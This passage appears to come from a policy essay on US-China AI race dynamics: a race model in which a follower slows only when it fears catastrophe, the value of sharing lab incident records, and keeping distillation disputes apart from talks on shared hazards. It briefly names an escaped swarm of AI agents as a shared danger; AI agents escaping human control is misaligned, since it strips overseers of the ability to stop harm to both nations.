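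The New Indian Express doubts that shutting China out will make it more careful. It describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a two-player race, in which the leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it decides that a catastrophe would be worse for it than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. If this is right, showing Chinese researchers the records of what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic could do more to bring about a joint slowdown than another export control, although export controls may still be worth having to preserve the lead.

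Keeping distillation separate from these talks would also help. An escaped swarm of agents or a new disease could harm both countries, so each has a reason to help prevent it even if they agree on nothing else. Copying American models through distillation helps Chinese developers, so American negotiators who want it to stop will have to offer something in return or threaten a penalty. If they make progress on shared hazards depend on progress on distillation, a commercial dispute could delay a warning that both countries need.
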